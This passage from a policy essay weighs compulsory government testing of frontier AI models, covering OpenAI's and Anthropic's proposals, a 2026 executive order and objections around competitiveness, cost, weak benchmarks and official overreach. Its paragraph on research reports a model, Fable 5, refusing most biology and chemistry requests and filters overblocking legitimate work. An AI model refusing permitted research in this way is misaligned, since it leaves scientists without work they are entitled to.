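OpenAI has asked for the American centre to be better funded and better supported, which would address real weaknesses. But money alone would improve the government's findings without giving it any new power to act on them.

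OpenAI's proposal can complement Anthropic's, because a duty to be tested is of little use without competent testers, who can do little on their own about a developer that ignores them. The Federation of American Scientists argues for stronger evidence in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), its October analysis of Trump's order. It says people should not have to accept powerful AI systems on "institutional faith". By that standard, publishing the evidence matters as much as who gathers it, and more money for a centre that has mostly stopped publishing would not be enough.

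### Objections to compulsory tests

The most influential objection in Washington is that testing would slow American companies down. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump put off signing an earlier version of his order because he feared it could dull the country's technological edge. Mitchell reports that the postponement followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. A rule that applied to every large American developer would at least avoid favouring careless developers over careful ones, the problem Anthropic complained of when it gave up its promise to pause. Competition from Chinese developers is harder to address, because an American law couldn't make them wait.

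Money is a weaker objection for companies this size. Active Site's laboratory trial cost less than 0.4% of the $500 million revenue figure in Anthropic's proposal. Delay is a much bigger problem, because a law that required such a trial before every release would hold each model back for months. A workable law would follow Righetti's plan of quick tests on each model and an occasional large trial.

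Critics can also point out that the tests are too poor to carry legal consequences. Anthropic concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Because the trials are small and the benchmarks disputed, a fixed pass mark could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and companies would learn to aim for the mark. This is a good argument against an automatic ban but a poor one against making companies run tests and publish them, because that is how the tests would improve. Lawmakers could start with those duties and add a power to block models later, which is close to the gradual approach Anthropic suggests.

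Some people worry more about giving officials the power to restrict models at all, since an administration could use it against a company it disliked. Anthropic suggests making the agency persuade a court before it can restrict a model, with temporary orders for emergencies and the same standards for every developer. Courts would slow the government down and have to hear some evidence in secret, but they already do both in other national security cases. The protection seems worth the delay after a year in which the White House kept its testing framework secret.

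Compulsory testing could also hinder legitimate research. A company will block too many requests if it faces penalties for underestimating a danger but none for overblocking. Even without legal pressure, Fable 5 turned most biology and chemistry requests away from its best model. A law could require companies to publish how often their filters stop legitimate research and to offer vetted scientists another way to get access. Anthropic's proposal for developers contains neither requirement.

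Finally, a government can act on a finding without changing the model. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the biological risks of general-purpose AI as one part of prevention, along with rules for biological data, specialised AI tools, laboratories and the screening of DNA orders. If testers found that a freely downloadable model helped beginners overcome a particular obstacle, the government could not recall the copies, but it could still make the materials harder to buy, provided the testers had told it which obstacle the model helped them overcome.
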